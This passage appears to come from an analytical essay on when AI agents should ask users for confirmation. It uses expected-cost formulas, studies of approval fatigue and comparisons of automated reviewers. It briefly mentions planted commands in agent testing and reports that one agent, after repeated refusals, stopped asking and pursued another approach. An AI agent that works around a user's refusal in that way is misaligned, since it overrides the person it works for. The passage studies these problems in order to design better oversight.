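If *g* is the probability that the user wants the meeting, acting is worth *g*, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*g*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*g*. LookOut should do nothing when *g* is below about 29%, act when it is above about 89%, and ask in between. These values are illustrative, but any set in which asking is a moderate compromise also produces two thresholds.

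For an agent that is already carrying out a task, a simpler rule is enough. Let *p* be the chance that the user would object to the next action, *H* the harm if it goes ahead anyway, *q* the chance that asking catches the objection, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Acting without asking has an expected cost of *pH*. Asking costs *c*, and the harm still occurs whenever the prompt fails to catch the objection, so asking is cheaper when

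*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to *pqH* > *c*.

Suppose the user would object to 1% of emails, an unwanted email does $200 of harm, and an interruption costs $0.50. If the user catches every unwanted email when asked, *q* is 100% and *pqH* is $2.00, which is more than the interruption costs. At a *q* of 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped the planted command, *pqH* falls to $0.27 and asking is no longer worthwhile. Asking breaks even when *q* is 25%.

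This result does not justify letting the agent act unchecked:

| What the agent does | Expected cost per email |
|---|---|
| Asks a user who catches every problem | $0.50 |
| Acts with no check | $2.00 |
| Asks a user who catches 13.6% of problems | $2.23 |
| Relies on an automated check that catches 89% | $0.22, plus the cost of the check |

Having no prompts leads to four times as much loss as having prompts that work, and prompts that nobody reads are slightly worse than none. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of planted commands, but those commands were plainly dangerous, so a similar check would probably catch a smaller share of tactless emails.

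Asking less often can also make each question more valuable. Suppose an automated check flags 5% of the emails, including 80% of those the user would object to. The chance that the user would object to a flagged email is then 0.01 × 0.80 / 0.05 = 16%. Even with *q* at 13.6%, *pqH* is now $4.35, so asking about these emails is clearly worthwhile. With one prompt for every 20 emails, the user might also read more carefully. The check still misses a fifth of the objectionable emails. If those could do serious damage, the check would need to be better or the user would need some other protection.

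The conclusion depends on *c*. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they approved every action. At $30 an hour, that time is worth about 7 cents, and asking would be worthwhile even with *q* at 13.6%. A cost of $0.50 makes sense only if the prompt also breaks the user's concentration. The formula also leaves out the effect that prompts may have on later ones. The testers caught fewer commands late in their sessions, and if earlier prompts caused this, each prompt makes the next one less effective.

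Better timing can make interruptions less disruptive. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept scheduling help when they were reading a longer message, so LookOut waited before offering it. In the *Hedwig* survey (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 11 of 21 software engineers wanted a coding agent to check in at key milestones. An agent can also complete only part of an action. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. An email agent in doubt could save a draft instead of sending the email.

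*H* and *c* are also preferences, and users may construct them on the spot. LookOut let users enter either the values or the thresholds, but someone who can't choose between "ask" and "automatic" is unlikely to have a firm view on whether their threshold is 80% or 90%. Rough figures are often enough. If the user reads every prompt, asking is worthwhile for any harm above $50, so the agent should ask whether a misdirected email would cost $100 or $400. The calculation applies only where the user has left the decision open. If they have told the agent to ask, it should ask, even when asking has a negative expected value.

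### Three policies

An agent can follow the user's declared settings strictly until the user changes them. This makes it predictable and respects the user's authority, but a setting picked in ten seconds at setup stays in force and keeps producing prompts. Giri and Raina say that after enough prompts, many Kiro users switched to letting it run every tool without approval. A strict policy of asking can therefore lead users to turn off approval checks entirely.

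A second policy updates the settings from behavior. Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, scores each proposed action with a statistical model that has 13 inputs, including the size of the change, its security risk and the developer's past approvals and refusals. The model adjusts after every decision. Hedwig runs high-scoring actions and lists them only in the session summary, runs middling ones with a note for later inspection, and asks before running low-scoring ones. The developer's hard constraints come first, and learning doesn't change them.

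Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total, after training it on invented decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer. Another AI model judged which operations needed a check-in. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about six operations, including all four that needed it. Claude Code, which had the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of those four. For the permissive developer, no operations needed a check-in, but Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never did. The test shows that Hedwig can respond to a history of approvals, but not that it learns what real developers want, since none took part.

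This policy can go wrong when developers approve requests without reading them. Hedwig took an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wanted fewer check-ins. Programmers typically approve about 97% of requests, so this rule would reduce checks for many who had stopped reading. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help to identify these people. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar problem with refusals, because "deny" can mean "not this action" or "not this approach". After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. A prompt could let users say whether they are rejecting the action or the approach.

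Under the third policy, behavior may tighten a limit or prompt a question, but only the user's agreement can loosen a limit. If a user recalls two messages to a client, the agent starts asking before it emails that client. If the user approves forty messages to colleagues, the agent may suggest sending such messages without asking, but it keeps asking until the user accepts. With the figures above, one unwanted email does as much harm as 400 interruptions, so mistaken loosening is usually worse than mistaken tightening. The policy also fits the principle that an inference about someone's wishes can make a representative more cautious but can't give it new authority.

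A serious argument against this policy is that if limits tighten automatically but loosen only on request, random behavior will tighten them over time. Suppose a user reverses 3% of an agent's actions for no lasting reason, and the agent starts asking about any kind of action after one reversal. After 50 actions of one kind, the chance that the agent has started asking about that kind is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. Waiting for three reversals would cut this to 19%, but the agent would then respond more slowly to real objections. The extra prompts could make the user read less carefully, which would make the policy less safe than the one it replaced.

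Tightening a limit can also do direct harm, as when an agent stops to ask about a ride while its user is rushing to catch a flight. And users may agree to a looser limit without reading the request, in which case the third policy differs from the second only in requiring an extra click.

These objections are reasons to change the policy more than to abandon it. An automatic restriction could expire after a month unless the user keeps it, since expiry only restores the limit the user chose. The restriction should change "allow" to "ask" rather than "never", and the agent should explain why. Offers to loosen limits should be rare and narrow, and come with examples in a periodic review rather than among the daily prompts. The policy will still interrupt some people more than they would like. For actions that users can easily reverse, the second policy is probably better.

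### How current reviewers decide

The automated reviewers in Kiro and Claude Code handle actions that the user's rules don't settle. During a week of testing inside Amazon, Kiro's reviewer handled about 30% of the agent's actions and passed roughly 0.6% of all actions on to the user. The median review took less than a second, but Kiro charges customers for it.

These systems follow the first policy wherever a rule applies. Where no rule applies, they mainly estimate whether an action is safe rather than learn what a particular user would approve. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier had too little information about the user's environment. About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May show auto mode blocking an action. An engineer there still verifies each action by hand when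 working on production systems.

Kiro's reviewer is off until the user turns it on, so users who have it have agreed to the loosening, as the third policy requires. Anthropic turned on Claude Code's reviewer for many users when it changed the default in August, without asking them first. After repeated blocks, Kiro prompts the user to allow or deny the action once, or to create a rule. A decision about one command can become a standing permission only if the user chooses to create a rule.

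Both reviewers leave the user fewer actions to check, as the rule for asking recommends. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Neither company has published figures on whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, so the benefit to *q* is still a guess.

### Different rules for initiative, transparency and confirmation

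An agent can fairly safely learn how much initiative a user wants from their behavior, provided its unrequested work stays private and easy to discard. LookOut learned which messages were about meetings by noting when users opened their calendar soon after reading one. If a user ignored an offer of help, it waited a while, then withdrew. An email agent could similarly propose fewer follow-ups to someone who keeps deleting them. It shouldn't read private files or spend money to find something useful to do, because deleting a draft wouldn't undo either. Some unwanted help also does harm that deletion can't undo. An agent that drafts a birthday message, for example, may spoil something its user wanted to write. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation.

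Transparency settings need different rules for what the agent displays and what it records. The display can safely adapt to what the user opens, because the user can expand a summary that is too short, but nobody can recover a log that the agent never kept. Since people may want an audit trail even if they skip the agent's reasoning, Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to find instead of simply showing more. The agent should therefore not stop logging just because the user never opens the log, but the user should be able to delete old records, which can contain private data.

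Confirmation needs the most caution because it often comes just before something irreversible. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. Whether an action can be undone matters more than its type. If moving a file to the wrong folder costs $2 to fix, then at a 1% chance of objection *pH* is only 2 cents, and the agent should move the file and report it. A company can sometimes make an action reversible, for instance by holding each outgoing email for ten minutes in an outbox where the user can cancel it. That would reduce *H* without adding a prompt, but only for users who check the outbox in time.
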